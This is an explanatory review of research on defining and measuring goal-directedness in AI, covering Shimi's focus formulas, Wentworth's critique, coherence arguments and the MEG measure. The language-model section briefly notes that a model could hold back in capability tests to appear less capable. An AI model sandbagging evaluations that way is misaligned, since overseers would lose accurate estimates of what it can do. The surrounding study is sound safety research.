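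Mark Xu developed the alternative in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* (2021), as part of research at MIRI. On this account, a system is mechanistically goal-directed if its internals separate into a goal and a process that optimises for it. Xu compared this with finite automata, simple machines that read symbols and move between states. A nondeterministic automaton can have several possible next states for the same symbol, while a deterministic one has exactly one. Any nondeterministic automaton has a deterministic equivalent that accepts exactly the same inputs, but it may be far larger, with up to 1,024 states in place of 10. The larger machine behaves like a nondeterministic automaton, in that its behaviour is simpler to describe that way, but its mechanism is deterministic. Similarly, a system could behave as if it had a goal without containing one.

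Xu conjectured that this rarely happens when goals are complicated and environments diverse. A collection of rules of thumb may solve some mazes as well as a systematic search does, but could less clearly achieve a complicated goal reliably in many settings. Shimi broadly agreed, at least for competent systems that adapt well. He added that the two maze-solvers would behave differently in some maze, so only limited tests would hide the difference between them. Xu excluded far-sightedness because a far-sighted system and a short-sighted one may differ in a single number, the discount on later rewards.

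### Four numbers for every goal

Shimi published a new version of focus in March 2021, in *Behavioral Sufficient Statistics for Goal-Directedness*. As Collman had suggested, a goal g is now a function that gives a set of target states for each environment E. The environments form a finite set, Envs, and S_E is the set of states in E. The system is a program, π, and Shimi considered only goals with K(g) < K(π). This excludes goals that contain a copy of the system, such as "wherever π ends up", but it also leaves very short programs with hardly any possible goals.

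For each remaining goal, focus consists of four numbers, which Shimi intended to lie between 0 and 1. The last three correspond to three of the tests from the literature review, but not to the test for far-sightedness.

*Complexity* is 1 − 1/K(g). A goal that takes 10 bits to specify scores 0.9, and one that takes 100 bits scores 0.99. Shimi wanted this number mainly to compare goals that score similarly on the other three and judge which one training is more likely to produce.

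*Generalization* is the share of starting states from which the system reaches the goal, less a correction for goals that are easy to reach by accident:

gen_g = max(0, (1/|Envs|) Σ_E [successes in E / |reachable_g(E)| − triviality_g(E)])

Here, reachable_g(E) is the set of starting states from which the goal is possible. Triviality is 1 divided by the number of steps a randomly moving system needs before its probability of being in a goal state passes some threshold. Suppose there is only one environment, with 10 states in reachable_g(E), the system succeeds from 9 of them, and random movement takes 20 steps to pass the threshold. Triviality is then 1/20 = 0.05, and generalization is 0.9 − 0.05 = 0.85. For the goal "any state", random movement passes the threshold at once. If that counts as one step, triviality is 1 and generalization is 0, so this trivial goal no longer gets the top score,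 as it did in 2020. Shimi did not know how to choose the threshold.

*Efficiency* compares the system's speed with that of an optimal policy. Let Envs⁺ be the environments in which the system succeeds at least once, and S⁺_E the starting states in E from which it succeeds:

eff_g = (1/|Envs⁺|) Σ_E∈Envs⁺ (1/|S⁺_E|) Σ_s∈S⁺_E (optimal steps from s / steps π takes from s)

A system that takes 8 steps where 4 would do has an efficiency of 4/8 = 0.5. Failures don't count, so a system that succeeds only once, by the shortest route, has a perfect efficiency of 1.

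*Explainability* is meant to capture the intentional stance. It compares the system with a policy μ, which results from reinforcement learning on the goal and need not be optimal:

expl_g = max_μ (1/|Envs|) Σ_E (1/|S_E|) Σ_s pred_E(π, μ, s)

pred_E(π, μ, s) = (1/T) Σ_t [max_a q_μ(s_t, a) − q_μ(s_t, a_π)] / max_a q_μ(s_t, a)

(Shimi wrote π_g instead of μ in the first line.) The action value q_μ(s_t, a) is the expected total reward from taking action a in state s_t and then following μ. The action that π takes is a_π, and T is the number of steps. The fraction measures how much worse the system's action is than the best one available, as measured by q_μ. Shimi required μ to do n times better than random movement, to stop aimless policies from serving as μ, but he had no way to choose n.

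A separate score measures how well a short program that does not refer to goals predicts the same actions. Subtracting this score from explainability should give a result between −1 and 1. A positive result means the goal explains the system better than a simple mechanism does.

Generalization and efficiency both depend on success. AlphaGo almost never beats AlphaZero, so against it AlphaGo's generalization towards winning is close to 0, and its efficiency is averaged over almost no wins. Only explainability could still give evidence that it was trying to win. But when Shimi considered how to choose the goal that best represents a system, he relied mainly on generalization and suggested looking for a goal that scored about twice as high as the next. By that rule, a player who always loses could not have winning as its representative goal. When a commenter asked how the numbers related to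 safety, Shimi answered that a system with one dominant goal seemed more at risk of the problems Shah had connected with goal-directedness.

### Wentworth's objections

The post's title referred to sufficient statistics, a technical term for summaries that lose no relevant information. For example, if someone tosses a coin of unknown bias 100 times, the number of heads is as useful for predicting the next toss as the full record. Wentworth pointed out that Shimi had only argued that his numbers were relevant. To call them sufficient, he needed to show that nothing else about the system could matter. Shimi admitted he had no such argument, though he still thought the claim was a productive starting point.

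Wentworth also argued that the formulas were arbitrary. He asked why explainability used maximums and averages, and why it didn't take the logarithm of the action values first. Suppose the best action has a value of 10 and the system's action has a value of 8. The deviation is (10 − 8)/10 = 0.2. Adding 90 to both values doesn't change the goal, the preference between the actions or the system's behaviour, but it reduces the deviation to (100 − 98)/100 = 0.02.

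The formula also fails on the post's own reward, which is −1 for every state outside the goal and 0 in the goal, where the episode ends. Action values are then never positive. If the best action leads to the goal in 4 steps and the system's action leads there in 6, the values are −4 and −6, and the fraction is (−4 + 6)/(−4) = −0.5. Perfect agreement with μ gives 0, and disagreement gives a negative number with no lower limit. Explainability is therefore at most 0, and the score for a simple mechanism is at least 0, so no goal could explain a system better than a mechanism does. Positive action values would keep the fraction at or above 0, but the maximum would then wrongly select the μ with which the system disagrees most.

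Dividing by the gap between the best and worst actions would fix the range and make added constants harmless. Subtracting the result from 1 would make a high score mean a good explanation. But other repairs would also work and would give different numbers, which supports Wentworth's broader point. He held that if several non-equivalent formulas seem equally plausible, nobody yet understands the concept well enough to measure it. He called the numbers proxies, like counting how often a person presses an approval button to judge how good an AI's actions are. Proxies break down when something optimises for them, for instance by adding a large constant to the action values.

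After a private conversation, Shimi told readers he agreed with Wentworth. He compared the requirements on a definition to a set of equations. If many formulas satisfy them all, presenting one as the solution is misleading. He had started looking for arguments about generalization, explainability and efficiency that would leave only one formula.

### The wasp in the trap

Morgan Rogers continued the project in 2022 under Shimi's supervision, in a series of posts called *Goal-directedness via explanations*. Rogers started from explainability and judged explanations by their accuracy, power and simplicity. Like Shimi, Rogers wanted to keep success out of the measure. A zebra swimming across a river as fast as it can should count as equally goal-directed whether or not a crocodile catches it.

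Wasps that fly into traps baited with sugar syrup show why it is hard to measure pursuit of a goal apart from success. They are clearly trying to get syrup, but they usually die in the trap, so comparing their behaviour with the best way to get syrup would miss their goal. Rogers instead considered scoring a goal from 0 to 1 by how much of the possible reward the behaviour earns. If a wasp collects a tenth of the syrup it could have had, the goal "get syrup" scores 0.1. But the goal "get trapped" scores 1, so it seems to explain the wasp's behaviour better.

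In a later post on LessWrong, Rogers proposed including the agent's constraints in the explanation, such as imperfect reasoning, limited knowledge and inaccurate beliefs. For example, a wasp that wants syrup and does not know about traps would fly into a syrup trap. But constraints can excuse too much, since one could also say that a falling stone wants to fly but lacks the means. To prevent this, each added constraint has to count against an explanation. Rogers's requirement that explanations be simple could do this, but only with a measure of complexity that applies to both goals and mechanisms.

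## Do coherence arguments still point to goals once goals are restricted?

Restricting what counts as a goal answers Shah's vacuity objection but leaves a gap in the coherence argument. The theorem guarantees only that a coherent agent maximises some utility function. If few utility functions count as goals, the agent may be maximising one that doesn't. Concluding that the agent has a goal requires a further premise, for instance that a simple goal best explains its behaviour, or that training favours agents with simple goals.

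If a robot twitches left or right 100 times at random, listing the twitches takes 100 bits, and fewer than one such sequence in 1,000 has a program shorter than 90 bits. A utility function that gives 1 to this exact sequence and 0 to all others has to contain the sequence, so it takes about as many bits as the list and explains nothing. If the robot instead makes 100 moves through a maze to the far corner, with four possible directions per move, a list of the moves could take 200 bits. But if the maze has only one direct route, "go to the corner" predicts every move, and naming one of four corners takes 2 bits. The observer also needs a map and a program for finding routes, but these work just as well for other goals and starting points.

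Shimi's condition K(g) < K(π), which requires a goal to have a shorter program than the system, only partly does this. It rules out a goal that lists 100 twitches when the robot gets its twitches from a random number generator, because the robot's program is much shorter than the goal's. A robot that stores the sequence in memory is harder to classify, because its program contains the same 100 bits as the goal (Shimi's definition allows this goal if each state includes a record of past twitches). Which program is shorter then depends on a few bits of overhead that vary with the programming language.

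The condition also gets weaker as systems get larger. For a program of a million bits, it allows a goal of 999,999 bits, which could copy most of the program's behaviour. It also does not require the goal to predict anything. A better test would add up the bits needed for the goal, the planner and any wrong predictions, then compare the total with the shortest mechanical description. Ronny proposed something close to this in a comment on Shah's post.

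### Which differences between outcomes matter?

Ngo had already examined what happens when preferences cover only states. He imagined a traveller who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley and $50 to return to San Francisco. A traveller who cares only about where they are has wasted $150, and can't claim, as the pizza customer could, to have wanted that exact history. Under this restriction, some behaviour does count as incoherent, but some reasonable goals are also excluded. An author might want at least one person to read their book every year for a thousand years, and the state of the world in any single year might not show whether this has happened.

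Even preferences over states can rationalise any behaviour. An agent that is indifferent between all states can do anything without contradicting its preferences. One commenter replied that for a reward function drawn at random from a continuous distribution, the probability of a tie for the best course of action is zero. But Ngo also pointed out that an observer who doesn't know what an agent believes can always suppose strange beliefs that justify its actions. And the traveller never returns to exactly the same state, because they are older and have new memories. Someone has to decide which differences count, and Ngo thought it better then to talk about goal-directedness, which is openly subjective.

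Wentworth's *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024) uses a narrower restriction. The current state and action fully determine the next state, and the agent cares only about the state at some final time. Its utility function therefore cannot reward one sequence of twitches over another that leads to the same final state. This follows from the restriction alone, without requiring the agent to be coherent.

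Wei Dai tried to justify a restriction instead of assuming one. Dai suggested treating two histories as the same outcome if no optimisation process in our part of the universe is likely to distinguish between them. No such process is likely to distinguish between different orders of random twitches, so no utility function over these outcomes could single out one order. Ngo replied by quoting Shah, who agreed that nobody would build an agent with such odd preferences but pointed out that this was an argument from empirical facts about people. Ngo added that coherence arguments don't help much once someone relies on such facts.

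In a separate post, Dai gave three ways in which even a highly optimised agent might fail to be coherent:

- Training cannot cover every situation, so the agent may behave incoherently in an unfamiliar one. However, an agent trained on enough situations might become an explicit maximiser and remain one.
- Eric Drexler, who studies AI as a collection of services, suggested limiting how much computation AIs use, and removing incoherence takes computation. But a developer who ignored the limit could gain a large advantage.
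- Designers may want incoherence. Peter Eckersley suggested that an AI could handle moral uncertainty by giving each decision to a randomly chosen moral theory. The danger is that one theory might use its turn to rewrite the AI in its own favour.

Kosoy reviewed Shah's post and disagreed with his conclusions. Kosoy read it as part of a case for solving alignment by designing AI that is not goal-directed. Shimi and co-authors drew on Ngo, Dai and Kosoy, who all made their contributions before the 2021 literature review.

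### Coherence as a pressure

Grace argued that coherence could make goals more likely without making them logically necessary. An observer can always invent a utility function that fits a creature's behaviour, but the creature's actual preferences may still conflict. Grace's example is an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to $7 a week to add morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week for less access than the original $5 membership gave. If the program wants its user to have both money and a good membership but weighs them inconsistently, it has a reason to change. Its designers have a similar reason to change it, and competition may favour programs without this inconsistency.

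Grace expected such repairs to produce recognisable goals. Someone who is indifferent to trading anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one is more likely to settle on twelve than to start wanting one particular sequence of trades. An agent that wastes less also has a stronger effect on the world, just as two drivers with different destinations get further if they stop swapping seats. This argument supplies a version of the missing premise, but only for agents that already have preferences about ordinary things. Grace did not know how strong the pressure towards coherence is, and noted that humans are still not coherent after hundreds of thousands of years.

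In the comments, Shah and Grace found that they largely agreed. Coherence might turn a weakly goal-directed agent, with some drive towards something at least some of the time, into one that pursues outcomes consistently. Shah objected to the earlier step from intelligence to having any goals. He thought it at best questionable whether GPT-3, a language model from 2020, cared about anything. In its summary of the debate, AI Impacts likewise made the pressure towards goals conditional on "some minimal initial level of goal-directedness". Rob Bensinger of MIRI suggested that Shah replace "imply" in his title with "entail", since people often use "imply" for probabilistic support, and LessWrong now lists the post under that wording.

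Ngo was less satisfied, because he thought nobody had explained what it means for a real agent to maximise expected utility. He compared utility to the health points of a game character, who dies when the points reach zero. One could prove theorems about health points, but a doctor could not learn from them what a healthy liver looks like. Kokotajlo answered that a theorem doctors could use to prioritise patients by health points would still be a great advance. Ngo agreed that it would help with setting priorities, but not with designing an artificial liver, which he thought was closer to designing an AI.

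Grace's post does not discuss Shimi's work, but Shimi joined this exchange. He thought the mistake was to treat every utility function as equally meaningful, and expected a suitably restricted set could capture most of what matters about goal-directedness. Ngo answered that early AI researchers had tried to map internal concepts onto mathematical formalisms and failed badly. Shimi replied that this might be easier when the aim is only to make sense of behaviour, not to build more capable systems.

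### Agents without a utility function

*There are no coherence theorems* (2023), by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, attacks an earlier part of the argument. An agent might have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a lost wedding album, and still have none when someone adds a dollar to the egg. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. It differs from indifference, because an indifferent agent would prefer the egg with the dollar. A preferential gap violates completeness, so no expected-utility function can represent the agent's preferences.

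Such an agent can avoid exploitation by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Suppose it can take the egg with a dollar or move on to a choice between the album and the egg alone. Without the rule, it might move on, since it doesn't prefer the egg with a dollar to the album, and then take the egg alone, since it doesn't prefer the album to that, losing a dollar for nothing. With the rule, it takes the album after moving on. Thornley proves that, if the agent's strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee its choices, the rule never makes it act against a preference. Gustafsson's money pumps for the other three axioms assume completeness, so they don't force this agent to become a maximiser either.

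One commenter objected that Thornley defined "coherence theorem" too narrowly. The commenter read Yudkowsky as saying that such a theorem need only show that an agent which avoids some kind of self-defeating behaviour has some coherence property. Results of that kind could then still be called coherence theorems, but the property might be weaker than maximising expected utility. Thornley does not discuss Shimi's work, but Thornley's argument limits what restricting utility functions can achieve, because an agent with preferential gaps has no utility function to restrict. Such an agent could still have goals, since it might reliably work to get the dollar whenever it chooses between an egg with a dollar and an egg without one.

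### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

With a restricted set of goals, researchers can measure how well any of them explains a particular system. Matt MacDermott and colleagues developed one such measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. They based it on Dennett's intentional stance and on Brian Ziebart's mathematics for inferring goals from behaviour, not on Shimi's focus. For a given utility function U, the calculation has three steps:

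1. For each level of expected utility that some policy can achieve, find the most random policy that achieves it.
2. Use each of these policies to predict the system's choices, and keep the one that predicts best.
3. Subtract the score of a prediction that gives every option the same probability.

In symbols:

MEG_U(π) = max_μ E_π[Σ_D (log μ(D | Pa_D) − log(1/|dom(D)|))]

Here μ is one of the policies from step 1, and E_π is an average over the system's behaviour. The sum is over all decisions D. Pa_D stands for the variables that directly influence D, and |dom(D)| is the number of options at D. The logarithms are natural.

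For example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and goes one way. Getting the cheese has a utility of 1 and missing it −1. For a single decision, the policies from step 1 choose each option with a probability proportional to e^(β × expected utility), where a higher β means more reliable choices. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction uses β = log 2, and the score is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 + log 2 = 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, and one that chooses at random scores 0. A mouse that always goes away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because MEG measures how unlikely the result is to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues note that a minus sign could mark such cases.

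Adding a constant to U doesn't change MEG, because it multiplies every e^(β × expected utility) by the same factor, which cancels in the probabilities. Wentworth's complaint about Shimi's explainability formula therefore doesn't apply to MEG. Multiplying U by 2 doesn't change MEG either, because the best β halves. With a simpler method that fixed β at 1, doubling the utilities would raise its predictive score for the perfect mouse from −0.13 to −0.018.

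MEG also allows for mistakes caused by poor information, provided the model includes that information. Suppose the mouse cannot see the cheese and always follows a smell that is right 80% of the time. The mouse scores 0.69, despite its misses, if the model includes the smell as the mouse's information, but only 0.19 if the model uses the cheese's actual position instead.

### What happens without a restriction?

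When U is unknown, MEG takes the highest score among a set of candidate utility functions. If the set includes every function of the system's own actions, the vacuity objection applies again, because every deterministic policy gets the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by measuring goals over other variables, such as states of the environment. They mention penalizing complex utility functions as an alternative.

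The twitching robot shows how much this choice matters. Suppose each twitch moves it one step, and a corner lies 100 steps to its right. One robot has a stored sequence of 52 right and 48 left twitches in no particular order, another always moves right, and a third uses a random number generator. Applying the formula gives these scores:

| Robot | Any function of its actions | Any function of its final position |
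|---|---|---|
| Stored sequence, ending 4 steps to the right | 69.3 | 2.6 |
| Always right, ending in the corner | 69.3 | 69.3 |
| Random number generator | 0 | 0 |

About 7.35% of all sequences end 4 steps to the right, so ending there is weak evidence of a goal and scores only −log 0.0735 = 2.6. Only one sequence in 2^100 ends in the corner, so ending there gets the maximum score of 100 × log 2 = 69.3. The random robot scores 0 for any utility function, but someone with a single recording of its moves could mistake it for the robot with the stored sequence.

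MacDermott and colleagues ran their experiments on a 4 by 10 grid, where an agent tries to reach a goal square without falling off a cliff and wind sometimes blows it off course. They first made a growing share of an optimal policy's moves random, from 10% to 90%. The policy's score fell towards 0, both for the true reward and for the best function a neural network found.

They then kept the policies optimal but enlarged the goal from one square to four. The score for the true reward fell, because success at an easy task is weaker evidence of trying. The 2020 version of focus did the opposite and gave the goal "any state" a perfect score. The neural network's score stayed high, because the agent always went to the nearest goal squares and so seemed to have a narrower goal than the one it was trained on.

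MEG gives less information about far-sightedness. MacDermott and colleagues proved that if a system can affect next week only through tomorrow, it must appear at least as goal-directed towards tomorrow as towards next week. Researchers can therefore find signs of a long-term goal without watching for long, but a high score for tomorrow doesn't show that the system cares about anything later.

The scores also depend on where a system spends its time. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores if their first moves differ and lead them to different places. Measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text would not be informative, because that text consists of the model's actions.

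### Language models

In 2025, Tom Everitt, a co-author of the work on MEG, joined Shah and others to evaluate large language models with a different method. As Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard describe it in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Everitt and colleagues first estimate a model's capabilities in controlled environments, then work out the best behaviour possible with those capabilities and compare it with what the model does. Suppose a model can do each of two steps correctly 90% of the time. If it uses its full ability, it should complete a task that needs both steps about 81% of the time. A success rate of 50% would suggest that the model isn't using its full ability.

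This standard comes closer than MEG to what Shimi wanted in 2020. AlphaGo could lose every game to AlphaZero and still count as fully goal-directed, as long as it played as well as it could. The weak point is the estimate of capability, because a model that also holds back in the controlled tests would seem less capable, and therefore more goal-directed, than it is.

Other researchers look inside the model. Dylan Xu and Juan-Pablo Rivera trained classifiers to recognise goal-directedness from a network's internal activity, treating sparse rewards in training as the sign of a goal-directed system. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-directedness in Language Model Agents*, posted on LessWrong in March 2026, examines both behaviour and internal representations. MacDermott and colleagues hoped to extend MEG to measure goals over a network's hidden states.

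### Can anyone measure it objectively?

Rajcic and Søgaard think not. They do not cite Shimi, but several of their objections concern problems he had faced. They argue that a mouse wandering at random in a grid without cheese counts as pursuing cheese, because no other behaviour would be better at getting it. They make a similar point about a mouse that ends up in a black hole whichever way it goes. Neither example is a strong objection to MEG, which gives a score of 0 when no action affects utility. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that 0 is also the highest possible score in the grid without cheese, but a score of 0 for every behaviour is not evidence of a goal.

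Their objection about detail is stronger. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or relief from hunger. It might want to eat the cheese now or claim it for later. Each description can fit everything the mouse has done so far but predict different behavior when the situation changes. An experimenter can test some of these differences, for instance by swapping one cheese for another, but only those they have already thought of.

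Other agents cause a further difficulty. If two mice compete for the same cheese, each one's best move depends on what the other will do. A mouse that walks away might have a poor sense of smell or might be bluffing. MEG treats a system as the only agent in its world, and Rajcic and Søgaard argue that the available methods for modelling several agents quickly require too much computation.

Rajcic and Søgaard also tested whether goals can be detected inside a network. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two artificial tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that networks can implement the same goal in too many ways for a probe to recognise it. But Xu and Rivera used activity rather than raw weights, so the experiment is weak evidence against their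 approach.

MacDermott and colleagues already accept part of the conclusion, since they describe MEG as the evidence that a chosen set of variables provides about a system's goals. The robot with the stored sequence scores 69.3 or 2.6 depending on that choice, and both calculations are correct. Yet two researchers who agree on the variables and the possible goals will get the same number, which they could not expect from intuition alone. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that such measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions and use the measures in suitable settings. They would rather observe AI systems in realistic simulations with other agents, but they acknowledge that the simulations could become outdated because people keep changing how they use these systems.
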